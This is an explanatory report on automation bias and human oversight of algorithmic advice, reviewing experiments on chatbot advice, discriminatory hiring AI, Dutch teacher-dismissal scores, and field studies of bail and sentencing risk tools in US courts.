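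Police and border officials face a related task when they compare two photographs while seeing an algorithm's decision. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked several hundred volunteers to judge whether pairs of faces showed the same person. Some pairs were labelled with an earlier decision, "same" or "different", which the researchers attributed to a computer or a person. The volunteers' judgements shifted towards the decision on the label, regardless of its supposed source.

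The volunteers were as good at telling matching pairs of faces from non-matching ones with the labels as without them, but the labels changed how much resemblance they required before accepting a match. Inattention can't explain this result. An officer may study both photographs carefully and still accept a weaker resemblance because the computer has already reported a match, and giving the officer more time might not prevent this.

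### Chatbots and "cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint from the Wharton School, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested advice from a chatbot. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and remains in charge of the problem.

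The participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, always with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

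That rate exaggerates the harm, because many of the people who followed the faulty chatbot would have been wrong anyway. People working alone got only 45.8% of the puzzles right, often because they fell for the same tempting answer that the chatbot gave. A better measure is the fall in accuracy of about 14 percentage points, to 31.5%, among people with access to a faulty chatbot. A correct chatbot raised accuracy to 71.0%.

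Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, and their confidence didn't fall significantly when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong. This matters in an office where staff refer doubtful cases to a supervisor, because an official who feels sure will not refer the case.

The effect also appeared in two further experiments. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes one with 485 participants, half of whom had 30 seconds per puzzle. The other paid participants for correct answers and gave them feedback after each answer. Shaw and Nave report that payment and feedback may have weakened the effect but did not remove it. People who trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence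 test followed them less often.

Wharton Executive Education (2026) quotes Shaw's view that AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt". Such fluent text could plausibly make wrong answers more persuasive than a bare score would, but the experiments don't test this. Every participant who consulted the chatbot got a written explanation, and no group got the same wrong answer as a number alone. Comparing the 79.8% with the 65% in the flight simulator doesn't help either, because the chatbot's users had chosen to ask for advice and the students had not. The simulator does show that people will follow curt messages at a high rate, so advice doesn't have to be eloquent for people to follow it. A proper test would give two groups of caseworkers the same files and the same wrong recommendations, with a paragraph of reasons for one group and only a score for the other.

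### Whether people and tools do better together

The flight simulator experiment showed that an aid can cause errors and still be worth having. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, an AI alone and the two together performed. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but it did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone, a small effect.

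The average conceals that the effect depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Adding the AI tended to improve the result when people were better, but adding people tended to worsen it when the AI was better. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the advice is bad. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, showed more promise. Nearly all the rights-affecting decisions that agencies make with software are in the less promising group.

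Three of the experiments above give enough figures for the same comparison:

| Experiment | People alone | Tool alone | People with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, cockpit events | 84% | 88% | 89% |
| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, new crimes | 60% | 68% | 62% |
| Shaw and Nave, puzzles | 46% | about 50% | about 51% |

(For the puzzles, the last two figures assume that the chatbot was right half the time.)

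In every row, people did better with the tool than without it, but never much better than the tool alone. The bail participants would have scored 68% by agreeing with the program every time. An agency that compares its reviewers only with officials who had no software will therefore see an improvement, even where the software alone would have done as well or better.

### What the laboratory leaves out

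Most of these participants were students or members of the public recruited online. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose lay people because judges differ in experience and in the attitudes of their local courts, which would have made the effect of the advice harder to isolate. The evidence is mixed on whether expertise helps people resist wrong advice. The cadets resisted it better than the public did, but the professional pilots shut down a healthy engine.

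Experiments also tend to remove a human reviewer's main advantage, which is having information about a case that the tool lacks. The bail participants saw a short paragraph containing an age, a charge and a criminal record, the kinds of facts a risk tool already uses. These studies may therefore underestimate what a well-informed official could contribute.

Tools in laboratory experiments give wrong advice much more often than a good tool in an office probably would. The chatbot was wrong on about half the puzzles. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A caseworker who meets one bad recommendation a month may therefore be more likely to accept it than any of these participants were. The bail task took 25 minutes and the aircraft survey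 took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short to show any loss of skill.

The stakes were low as well. The bail participants earned £2, and the cadets earned a bonus worth 0.1% of their course marks. Real consequences might make officials more careful than participants trying to finish a survey. They might also make officials more deferential to the algorithm, because a judge can lose an election if a released defendant commits a crime. None of the participants had a backlog of cases to clear by a deadline or had to explain an override to a manager, so these experiments can't measure how much fear of blame adds to people's errors.

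## Experiments on whether human review prevents discrimination

In the experiments described so far, advice counted as wrong when it gave a false answer, such as a fire warning for a healthy engine. But advice can discriminate without being false. A hiring tool that marks down women may predict performance fairly well on average and still treat a capable woman unfairly. A recruiter who checks only whether the tool's predictions come true won't notice the unfairness. Researchers who study discrimination therefore give people advice that favours one group and measure how far their choices shift towards that group. They also study how people respond to advice that favours neither group, because reviewers can have prejudices of their own.

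### The Joint Research Centre experiment

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for an experiment on whether human review prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

The applicants were real people too. A few months earlier, 528 members of the public had added up as many short sums as they could in five minutes and decided how much of an invested loan to pay back to the lender. The recruiters then chose whom to "hire" for the sums, the bankers chose whom to lend to, and both earned money for good choices. A recruiter got four points for each sum that a chosen applicant had solved, minus a wage of 100 points, and 100 points were worth €4.30.

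Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one person from each pair. Most pairs differed in either gender or nationality. The screen also showed age, education, income and an interview score. The researchers assigned the professionals to three conditions:

- 460 decided without AI.
- 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI, which used neither gender nor nationality.
- 477 saw grades from a discriminatory AI, which used both. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

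The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them a table listing the AI's preferred gender as "male".

The fair AI was fair only in the narrow sense that it did not use gender or nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues removed both from the model after they tried a standard correction, which gives some training examples more weight than others, and could not protect both attributes at the same time. Experts at a later workshop questioned whether leaving out such attributes guarantees fairness. For example, the model still used income, which can partly stand in for gender where women earn less.

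The professionals mostly ignored the AI's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers had predicted that people would follow the fair AI more often than the discriminatory one, but found no difference.

Ignoring the AI also cost the professionals money:

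| Average result | No AI | With fair AI | With discriminatory AI | Fair AI's own picks | Discriminatory AI's own picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid on a loan of 100 | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums solved by the person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 64.8 |

People with the AI did no better than people without it, and the professionals who decided alone did no better than random selection. The AI's advantage is probably exaggerated, because the researchers tested the models on the same pool of applicants used to train them. Still, the discriminatory AI made the most profitable picks in both tasks, so a professional who wanted to earn as much as possible had a reason to follow it.

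### How ignored advice can still discriminate

Although the professionals paid little attention to the AI, the discriminatory version still moved their choices against women and Italians. A weak influence can add up if it always pushes in the same direction.

Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women, choosing the woman about 54% of the time when a man and a woman were otherwise alike. Suppose that the discriminatory AI prefers the man in 800 of 1,000 such pairs (an invented figure), and that its advice decides one choice in ten and has no effect on the rest. People would then agree with the AI in roughly 55% of choices, as they did in the experiment, because they would agree with it by chance in half of the choices it didn't influence.

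Without AI, the professionals would choose 460 men. With AI, they would choose 494, made up of 414 in the 900 pairs they decided themselves and 80 in the 100 pairs the AI decided. The AI would therefore shift 34 jobs from women to men, even though the professionals seemed to mostly ignore it. If the AI made as many questionable recommendations but split them evenly between men and women, the number of men chosen would barely change.

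The example also helps explain a discrepancy in the published results. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that the discriminatory AI turned a bias against men into a bias against women. The detailed results in the longer report are more cautious. They show that the AI reduced the existing bias against men, and that among male professionals it became a bias against women. In the example, 494 men out of 1,000 is just under half, and the number would be 504 if the AI preferred the man in 900 pairs instead of 800. Because the overall result is so close to even, the direction of the shift is better established than whether the final bias was against men or women.

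The evidence on nationality is firmer. Professionals were less likely to choose Italian applicants when using the discriminatory AI. This was true even of Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italian applicants when deciding alone.

Professionals who used the fair AI no longer preferred women, but German professionals still favoured Germans. The reason the preference for women disappeared is unclear. The fair AI gave no grade for gender, so its grades could hardly have pushed anyone towards men. Perhaps the professionals took less notice of gender after seeing it labelled "irrelevant" in the AI's list of preferences. The original preference was also small enough that chance could account for part of the change.

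Gaudeul and colleagues conclude in the conference paper that they found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. This was algorithm aversion only in the loose sense that people rejected advice that would have earned them more. Nobody in the experiment got the same advice from a person, so it can't show whether people rejected the advice because it came from an algorithm. Recruiters might have been just as dismissive of a colleague who claimed to predict someone's arithmetic skills from their age and income. The low rate of agreement also doesn't rule out harmful deference, because the discriminatory AI did change decisions.

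EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight can't prevent discrimination by itself and may perpetuate it. That conclusion depends on the experiment's comparison of people using AI with people deciding alone. The professionals almost certainly discriminated less against women than the discriminatory AI would have if it had decided alone. In the invented example, the AI would have hired 800 men, while the professionals hired 494. But they achieved this by disregarding nearly all of the AI's advice, good and bad, and an employer who wanted that result could switch the tool off. With the fair AI, human review made matters worse in one respect, because the German professionals favoured Germans and the tool didn't.

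### What the professionals knew about their own decisions

After making their choices, the professionals rated the AI. Those who had used the discriminatory version rated it just as fair as the others rated the fair version, although the researchers had told them how it worked. People who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed it. An employer will therefore learn very little by asking reviewers whether a tool seems biased.

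Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 of the participants for an hour each, and seven of them, all Italian, also joined group workshops. Most didn't know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination. They tended to put their employer's interests first. One German banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Several participants would have accepted a biased recommendation if it fitted company policy.

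The researchers infer from this that overseers go along with discrimination when it serves their organisation's norms and goals. The interviews make that plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, since no group of professionals received instructions from an employer. The thirteen volunteers are also a small, self-selected group. If the inference is right, the "fitting intentions" that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer depend heavily on what her managers reward.

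The interviewees believed that they contributed by judging each case individually and by reading "soft" qualities, such as how a candidate comes across in an interview. They doubted that software could do this. Gaudeul and colleagues point out that prejudice can also easily enter at the interview. The models in the experiment took connections between facts into account, but the interviewees thought that only people do this and that an AI merely adds up points for each fact. This misunderstanding came partly from the on-screen explanations, which gave each characteristic its own plus or minus.

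They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI, and they wanted to find out afterwards whether a decision had been right. The bankers cared particularly about finding out, because a loan is eventually either repaid or not. Lenders get no such feedback on rejected applicants (the selective labels problem), so a lender who learns only from the loans she grants could keep an unfounded prejudice for years.

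### Three Dutch experiments on a low score

Testing whether the professionals ignored the AI because it was an AI requires giving some participants the same advice from a human. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that made this comparison.

Participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted how well she would perform. Half were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, half that consultants had, and all were told that the scores were 95% accurate. The scenario was inspired by the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithmic score despite a good reputation.

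Participants had to decide whether to believe the score or the written evaluation, because the two always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst evaluation, and in some versions she had the best. In the second and third experiments, the researchers changed this teacher's name for half the participants, from a typical Dutch name to El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent.

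The table shows how often participants dismissed the teacher with the lowest score:

| Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

(The figures for names cover only participants of Dutch descent, 792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants.)

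Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias. Neither group of citizens followed advice from the algorithm significantly more often than advice from the consultants, and the civil servants followed the algorithm's advice less often. Around 80% of the citizens dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

In the Dutch study, automation bias means trusting an algorithm more than a person in the face of the same contrary evidence. This is narrower than the usual meaning because it excludes someone who ignores that evidence whether the score comes from an algorithm or a consultant. But so few participants followed the score from either source that the conclusion also holds under the broader definition. The students in Skitka's flight simulator, who followed most of the wrong instructions, had to look away from a tracking task to find the contrary evidence. The school board members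 had it next to the score in a short table. This difference fits the theory that people defer when checking takes effort. The Dutch results may therefore not apply to an official who would have to open five attachments to find the favourable evaluation.

The 11% of participants who followed the score hadn't necessarily made a mistake either. If the score really is 95% accurate, it may deserve more weight than a paragraph from the personnel office, so these figures don't measure over-reliance.

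### Names, prejudice and a public scandal

Citizens were more likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher if she had a Moroccan name. This is selective adherence, because the score and the evaluation gave the same information regardless of her name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider the finding important, partly because people tend to hide their prejudices in surveys and experiments like this one often fail to detect them.

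The evidence is weak, however. About 47 of 383 participants dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name, and about 35 of 409 dismissed the one with the Dutch name. The difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.042), which the researchers justify on the grounds that they had predicted the direction. A two-sided test gives *p* = 0.083. When they excluded participants who hadn't read the task properly, the difference was no longer significant.

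Most of the gap in dismissals between the Dutch and Moroccan names came from participants who thought that consultants had produced the scores. Dismissals in that group rose from 6.2% for the Dutch name to 12.9% for the Moroccan one, compared with a rise from 10.6% to 11.6% in the group told that an algorithm had produced them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected an algorithm to make the problem worse by giving prejudice an air of objectivity, but they found no sign of this. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that algorithms protect people from prejudice. But it is weaker evidence that people follow *algorithms* selectively than its headline result suggests.

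The civil servants showed the opposite pattern, dismissing the teacher with the Moroccan name less often. They answered the survey in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of families, many of foreign descent, of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and to biased algorithms. The survey offers some support for this. Of the civil servants, 63% knew that public bodies use algorithms, and a third of the sample named the scandal as an example. Those who hadn't known about such algorithms followed the algorithm and the consultants about equally often.

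The scandal may instead have changed what civil servants were willing to show in a survey. A government-owned research programme ran the panel, which the government also uses to survey its staff. A civil servant who was asked that February to judge a teacher called El Amrani by an algorithm's score could probably guess what the survey was about. She might have answered carefully and then handled files at work as before.

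Publicity about a scandal protects claimants, at least for a while, if it makes officials more alert, but not if officials only answer surveys more carefully. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. It also can't show that the scandal had any effect, because the participants and the date changed at the same time. No civil servants took part in 2020, and no citizens took part in 2021. Civil servants might have treated the two teachers alike, or favoured El Amrani, even before the scandal. Repeating the survey with both groups some years later would show whether the reversal was temporary. Real decisions from before and after the scandal would be better evidence, because they aren't influenced by a wish to impress researchers.

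### Using the same score differently

American experiments on bail give more direct evidence of selective adherence to algorithms. Green and Chen (2019) gave members of the public details of arrests and asked them to predict whether the defendants would reoffend, with or without an algorithmic risk score. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's summary, participants followed the score more closely when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one. Green and Chen call such patterns "disparate interactions".

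A score can therefore disadvantage Black defendants even if it treats everyone alike. In a hypothetical example, a score rates 50 of 100 Black defendants and 50 of 100 white defendants as high risk, with equal accuracy for both groups. If people accept 80% of the high ratings for Black defendants and 60% of those for white defendants, they will detain 40 Black and 30 white defendants on the score's advice. An audit of the software alone would not detect this disparity.

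Alon-Barkat and Busuioc object that these experiments compared algorithmic advice only with no advice. Participants might have treated a probation officer's score just as selectively, in which case the cause would be prejudice about defendants rather than anything particular to algorithms. This distinction matters to a court choosing between software and a human expert, though it makes no difference to the defendant.

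Selective adherence doesn't always come from prejudice about a group. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), which found that police officers trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. An officer with good reasons for her view may be right to put more trust in advice that agrees with it. Such advice doesn't change her decision, but it can make her more certain and so less likely to look for evidence against her view. She dismisses advice that contradicts her, so an agency that bought the tool to provide a second opinion doesn't get one in the cases where it is needed.

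### Telling blind following from selective following

An overall agreement rate can't show whether staff follow advice blindly, whoever it concerns, or selectively. Suppose that two welfare offices use the same tool, and that half of its fraud warnings concern migrant families. The evidence behind the warnings is equally strong for all families:

| Share of warnings that staff accept | Migrant families | Other families | All families |
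|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Office B | 90% | 50% | 70% |

In Office A, the harm depends on the tool. If it wrongly flags migrant families more often, staff will wrongly investigate them more often. Correcting the tool would help, and so would anything that makes its errors easier to spot. In Office B, even an even-handed tool would leave migrant families worse off. That office needs to compare how staff treat similar warnings about different groups or, where the work allows, hide names and nationalities from staff.

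Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations document overrides, require reasons for them and check them for bias. In Office B, this would catch only part of the problem. Staff there override half of the warnings about non-migrant families, and each of those overrides may be reasonable. The unfairness is that staff accept warnings about migrant families without the same scrutiny, and a review of overrides would not examine those warnings. An agency would therefore do better to review a sample of accepted recommendations as well.

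Comparing acceptance rates can still mislead, because people who agree with advice might have made the same choice without it. Suppose one recruiter would choose the man in 60% of pairs without advice and another would choose him in 40%. If an AI that always recommends the man raises both rates by five percentage points, the recruiters will agree with it 65% and 45% of the time. The first recruiter seems to follow the AI selectively, even though the AI influenced both equally.

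In the Joint Research Centre experiment, the professionals' bias and the AI's bias seem to have added up. Gaudeul and colleagues write that professionals followed the discriminatory AI more often when it matched their own preferences. But they also found that those preferences affected choices about as strongly without AI as with either version of it. If so, a fairer tool removes only its own share of the discrimination, and the employer has to deal with the recruiters' share as it would without the software.

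To find out which pattern it has, an agency needs to know what its staff would decide without the tool. It could withhold the tool's advice in a random sample of cases and measure how much the advice changes decisions for each group. An equal change for every group would suggest that the tool needs fixing, while a larger change for one group would suggest a problem with how staff use it. If the gap between groups is just as wide without the advice, that would suggest prejudice that predates the tool.

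## Evidence from courts

Unlike laboratory studies, courts provide real decisions by professionals, with records of what the tool advised and what released defendants went on to do. Researchers have used these records to study whether advice changes judges' decisions, whether it improves them, and whether judges notice when it is wrong. These questions need different evidence because a tool can change many of a judge's decisions without improving them, and a judge who often overrides the tool can still accept many of its mistakes.

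### Finding out what jailed defendants would have done

The main obstacle, called the selective labels problem, is that nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. The records of released people with the same score cannot reliably fill this gap, because judges also see things that the score leaves out. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, gives a gang tattoo and an expression of remorse as examples. If a judge tends to jail men with gang tattoos, the men she releases are probably safer than the men she jails, even at the same score.

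Random assignment of cases to judges helps researchers estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, because each judge gets a similar mix of defendants. In an invented example, a strict judge releases 600 of her 1,000 defendants, and 10% of those released miss court or commit a crime. A lenient colleague releases 900 of 1,000, and 14% of those released do so. A straight line through these two points reaches about 15.3% at a release rate of 100%, so about 153 in every 1,000 defendants would miss court or commit a crime if the court released everybody. The strict judge released 60 such people. The other 93 or so must be among the 400 she jailed, so she jailed about 307 people who would have done neither.

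With many judges the line becomes more reliable. Its last stretch is still an extrapolation, because even the most lenient judge jails somebody.

Researchers can also randomize the advice, by showing it to the judge in half of all cases. Both halves then contain about the same number of defendants who would cause no trouble if released. Call that unknown number *G*, and let *R* be the number of them whom judges actually release, which researchers can count. The number wrongly detained is *G* − *R*, and comparing the two halves makes *G* disappear:

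(*G* − *R*with) − (*G* − *R*without) = *R*without − *R*with

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares judges' decisions with and without algorithmic advice. If judges who see the advice release 30 more defendants who then behave well, they also wrongly detain 30 fewer. The paper's analysis relies on this result, which shows whether advice raised or lowered the number of wrongful detentions, but not how many there were.

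Neither method improves the outcome data. Courts record arrests rather than crimes, and arrests depend partly on how many police officers work in an area. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in studies that use missed court dates as the outcome.

### Separating the recommendation from the score in Kentucky

Albright's study of Kentucky bail is the best evidence that a recommendation by itself can change judges' decisions, because she rules out the score as the cause.

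Kentucky's score came from twelve yes-or-no questions, which McKay reproduces. A pending case added 7 points, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse, a previous misdemeanour conviction and the lack of a settled local address added 2 each. A defendant with all four scored 13, which counted as moderate risk. One who also had no verified means of support scored 14, which counted as high risk. Judges saw the risk level but not the score.

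In the months before the law of June 2011, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32% of them. The law then recommended release without money bail for both risk levels. Judges had the same risk levels before and after the law, so if advice works only by informing them, their decisions should not have changed. Lenient decisions should have become more common if a recommendation also reduces the consequences a judge faces for a mistake.

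They rose by 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases, compared with high-risk cases. (McKay gives this figure for defendants just below the cut-off, but in the April 2025 version of Albright's paper the raw increase for that group is about 40%.)

Albright measured the gap between people who scored 13 and people who scored 14 before the law, and subtracted it from the gap afterwards. This was needed to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk labels, because judges had always seen "moderate" on one side of the cut-off and "high" on the other.

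The same law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may previously have ignored, so it could have changed their decisions through the level as well as the recommendation. Albright checked this at the lower cut-off, between scores of 5 and 6, where the level changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. Any jump in judges' decisions there must come from the level. The jumps before and after the law suggest that judges had already been using the level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the remaining cases, she estimates the effect of the recommendation itself at 30–40% for defendants near the upper cut-off.

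She also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges can easily see that such people are low risk without a label, yet lenient decisions in this group still rose by about 15 percentage points.

These checks make it hard to attribute the change to better information, but they are less decisive about whether concern about blame explains it. The figures would look the same if judges shared the legislature's aim of jailing fewer people or found a stated default easier to follow. Where voters elect judges, a better test would be whether judges close to an election respond more strongly.

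The effect was large, but judges probably still set money bail in around half of the cases where the law recommended against it, since a 50% increase on a base of 32% gives about 48%. An increase in releases also does not show by itself whether judges were deciding better or worse.

### Virginia's sentencing tool

In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk tool that recommends some offenders for diversion, meaning a punishment other than prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied how judges used it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, judges often overrode the tool, and its influence shrank over the years. If judges had grown complacent, they should have relied on the tool more as they got used to it.

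An offender's age, marital status and employment predicted when judges would be more lenient than the tool advised, while being Black predicted longer sentences. This looks like the selective adherence that Green and Chen found among members of the public, though here the judges and prison sentences were real. The pattern shows that an advisory tool can leave a racial gap in place, but it doesn't prove prejudice, because judges may have known things about these offenders that the data left out.

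Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. In the simulation, fewer people went to prison and sentences were shorter, but reoffending rose slightly. They assumed that people whom judges had imprisoned would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so the estimate is subject to the selective labels problem. If judges had good reasons for refusing to divert some offenders, the true increase in reoffending would be larger.

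### When judges override the tool

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, deal with the missing outcomes for detained defendants by using the near-random assignment of cases to bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Release rates fell sharply at the score where the city's tool switched from recommending release to recommending detention, which shows that the judges took its advice into account. But they also often overrode it, for both low- and high-risk defendants.

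The study compares each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If she releases 70% of defendants, her benchmark is a rule that releases the 70% with the lowest scores. This keeps a judge who releases more people on principle from looking worse than the tool merely because more releases create more chances for trouble. She can beat the benchmark only by predicting better than the tool who will cause trouble.

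Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the benchmark. Nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase.

These mistakes also harm defendants. If a judge releases 700 of 1,000 people, a 2.4-point increase in the share of released people who miss court or get arrested amounts to about 17 people. Because she releases 700 either way, about 17 people who would have done neither are jailed in their place.

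The remaining 10% of judges beat the tool in both accuracy and fairness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the number of judges as 62, so this group is about six people, and the findings about what distinguishes them are only suggestive. These judges were similar to the others in demographics, politics and years of experience. They overrode the tool about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. However, they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

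The successful judges seem to have made better use of facts that the tool didn't have. The others gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little, and not enough to aggravating circumstances, which predict more. They also overreacted after police arrested a released defendant for a serious violent crime. They became more likely to jail other defendants who were plainly low risk, and misconduct didn't detectably change.

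A survey of the same judges is consistent with this finding. The successful and less successful judges said they gave similar importance to facts the tool already used. But the less successful judges ranked demographic factors such as race much higher, while the successful ones cared more about mental health, substance abuse and what a defendant could afford to pay.

A court can't identify the judges who review software recommendations well by their seniority or by how often they disagree with the software. It has to look at what happened after their overrides. Most of the judges studied added more errors than they removed, even though pretrial tools leave many errors to correct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six such tools. When one defendant in a pair later caused trouble and the other didn't, the tools gave the first a higher score only 64–73% of the time, compared with 50%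 by chance.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a pretrial tool, the PSA, by randomizing its advice. The trial ran for two and a half years, according to a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). Court commissioners made the decisions and were free to depart from the tool's advice (Dane County Community Justice Council, *2024 Year in Review*).

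The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A local formula turns these scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a "signature bond", where the defendant promises to return to court but deposits no money.

PBS Wisconsin describes the case of Eddie Armstrong, who faced several misdemeanour charges and had missed court once before. The commissioner, Brian Asmus, considered it a "close call" and followed the algorithmic tool's advice to grant a signature bond. Two months later, Armstrong came to court with no new crimes on his record. In October, before his sentencing, he broke the promise he had made under the bond. Whether the decision looked like a success depended on when it was assessed, so a court can learn very little about its tool from a few memorable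 cases.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The last three rows of this table follow from the case counts they report:

| | Commissioner didn't see the advice | Commissioner saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Decision agreed with the tool | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail set when the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Signature bond granted when the tool recommended it | 85.1% | 88.6% |
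| Cash bail set, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

In these data, commissioners who had not seen the PSA's advice agreed with it 70% of the time. Seeing the advice raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, which is the measure of the tool's influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi instead report 70% as the rate at which judges who had the PSA followed it. The overall use of cash bail hardly changed, because the advice pushed some decisions towards cash bail and others away from it.

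Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the advice did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions for any of the three outcomes they used. The advice may have changed too few decisions to make a significant difference. If it moved commissioners only towards the tool's recommendations, it changed about 5.6% of decisions, so the error rate could have fallen by at most 5.6 percentage points, even if every change had been a correction. The commissioners also showed no clear improvement in choosing which recommendations to override.

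The figures come from interim data, which Ben-Michael and colleagues present as an illustration of their method. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarized the trial's final report for the county. The same commissioners saw the tool's scores in half of their cases, and its nine factors aren't hard to learn. If they began to apply the tool's logic to everyone, the trial would underestimate the tool's influence, and more data wouldn't fix that.

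Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimate that the PSA alone would have made worse decisions than the commissioners, whereas Angelova and colleagues found that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than a tool. The two studies make different comparisons. In Dane County, the local formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, far more often than commissioners set it. Most defendants cause no trouble, so each additional cash bail is more likely to be a mistake than a correction, at least if both kinds of mistake count equally. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, so their tool can't do worse than the judges by being stricter. The Dane County result may therefore reflect the county's threshold for recommending cash bail more than how well the PSA ranks defendants.

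### The Utah trial

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a larger trial of the same tool, covering 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges made the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing. They had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal history they chose to look up and, in a random half of cases, the PSA. They couldn't hear from the defendant or his lawyer, so they lacked much of the extra information that is supposed to make a human reviewer useful.

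Utah judges who did not see the tool's advice granted release without cash bail in 18% of cases, while the tool would have recommended it in 66%. Seeing the advice made judges more lenient. Among defendants for whom the tool recommended release without cash bail, 28% received it when judges saw the advice, compared with 20% when they did not.

Seeing the PSA's advice raised overall agreement with it from 42% to 48%. Agreement was higher in Dane County, Wisconsin, at 76%, but seeing the advice raised it by about six percentage points there too. The gap between the two places reflects how closely each court's habits already matched its local formula, so it does not mean that the PSA had far more influence in Wisconsin.

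Imai and colleagues argue that a risk score can't show whether Utah's judges decided better with the advice, because it estimates only what a defendant would do if released. Cash bail might keep one defendant out of trouble but make no difference to another with the same score, who would be arrested again either way, perhaps after paying the bail and going home.

Even detailed outcome data do not show whether cash bail was needed. In the group without advice, 14% of the people who received cash bail against the tool's recommendation were rearrested for a new crime within two years. Bail may have prevented some of the other 86% from committing a crime, so it cannot be assumed to have been needless for all of them. Imai and colleagues could estimate such effects because they had the whole file that each judge had seen, including the officer's statement, and could compare similar files that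 had led to different decisions.

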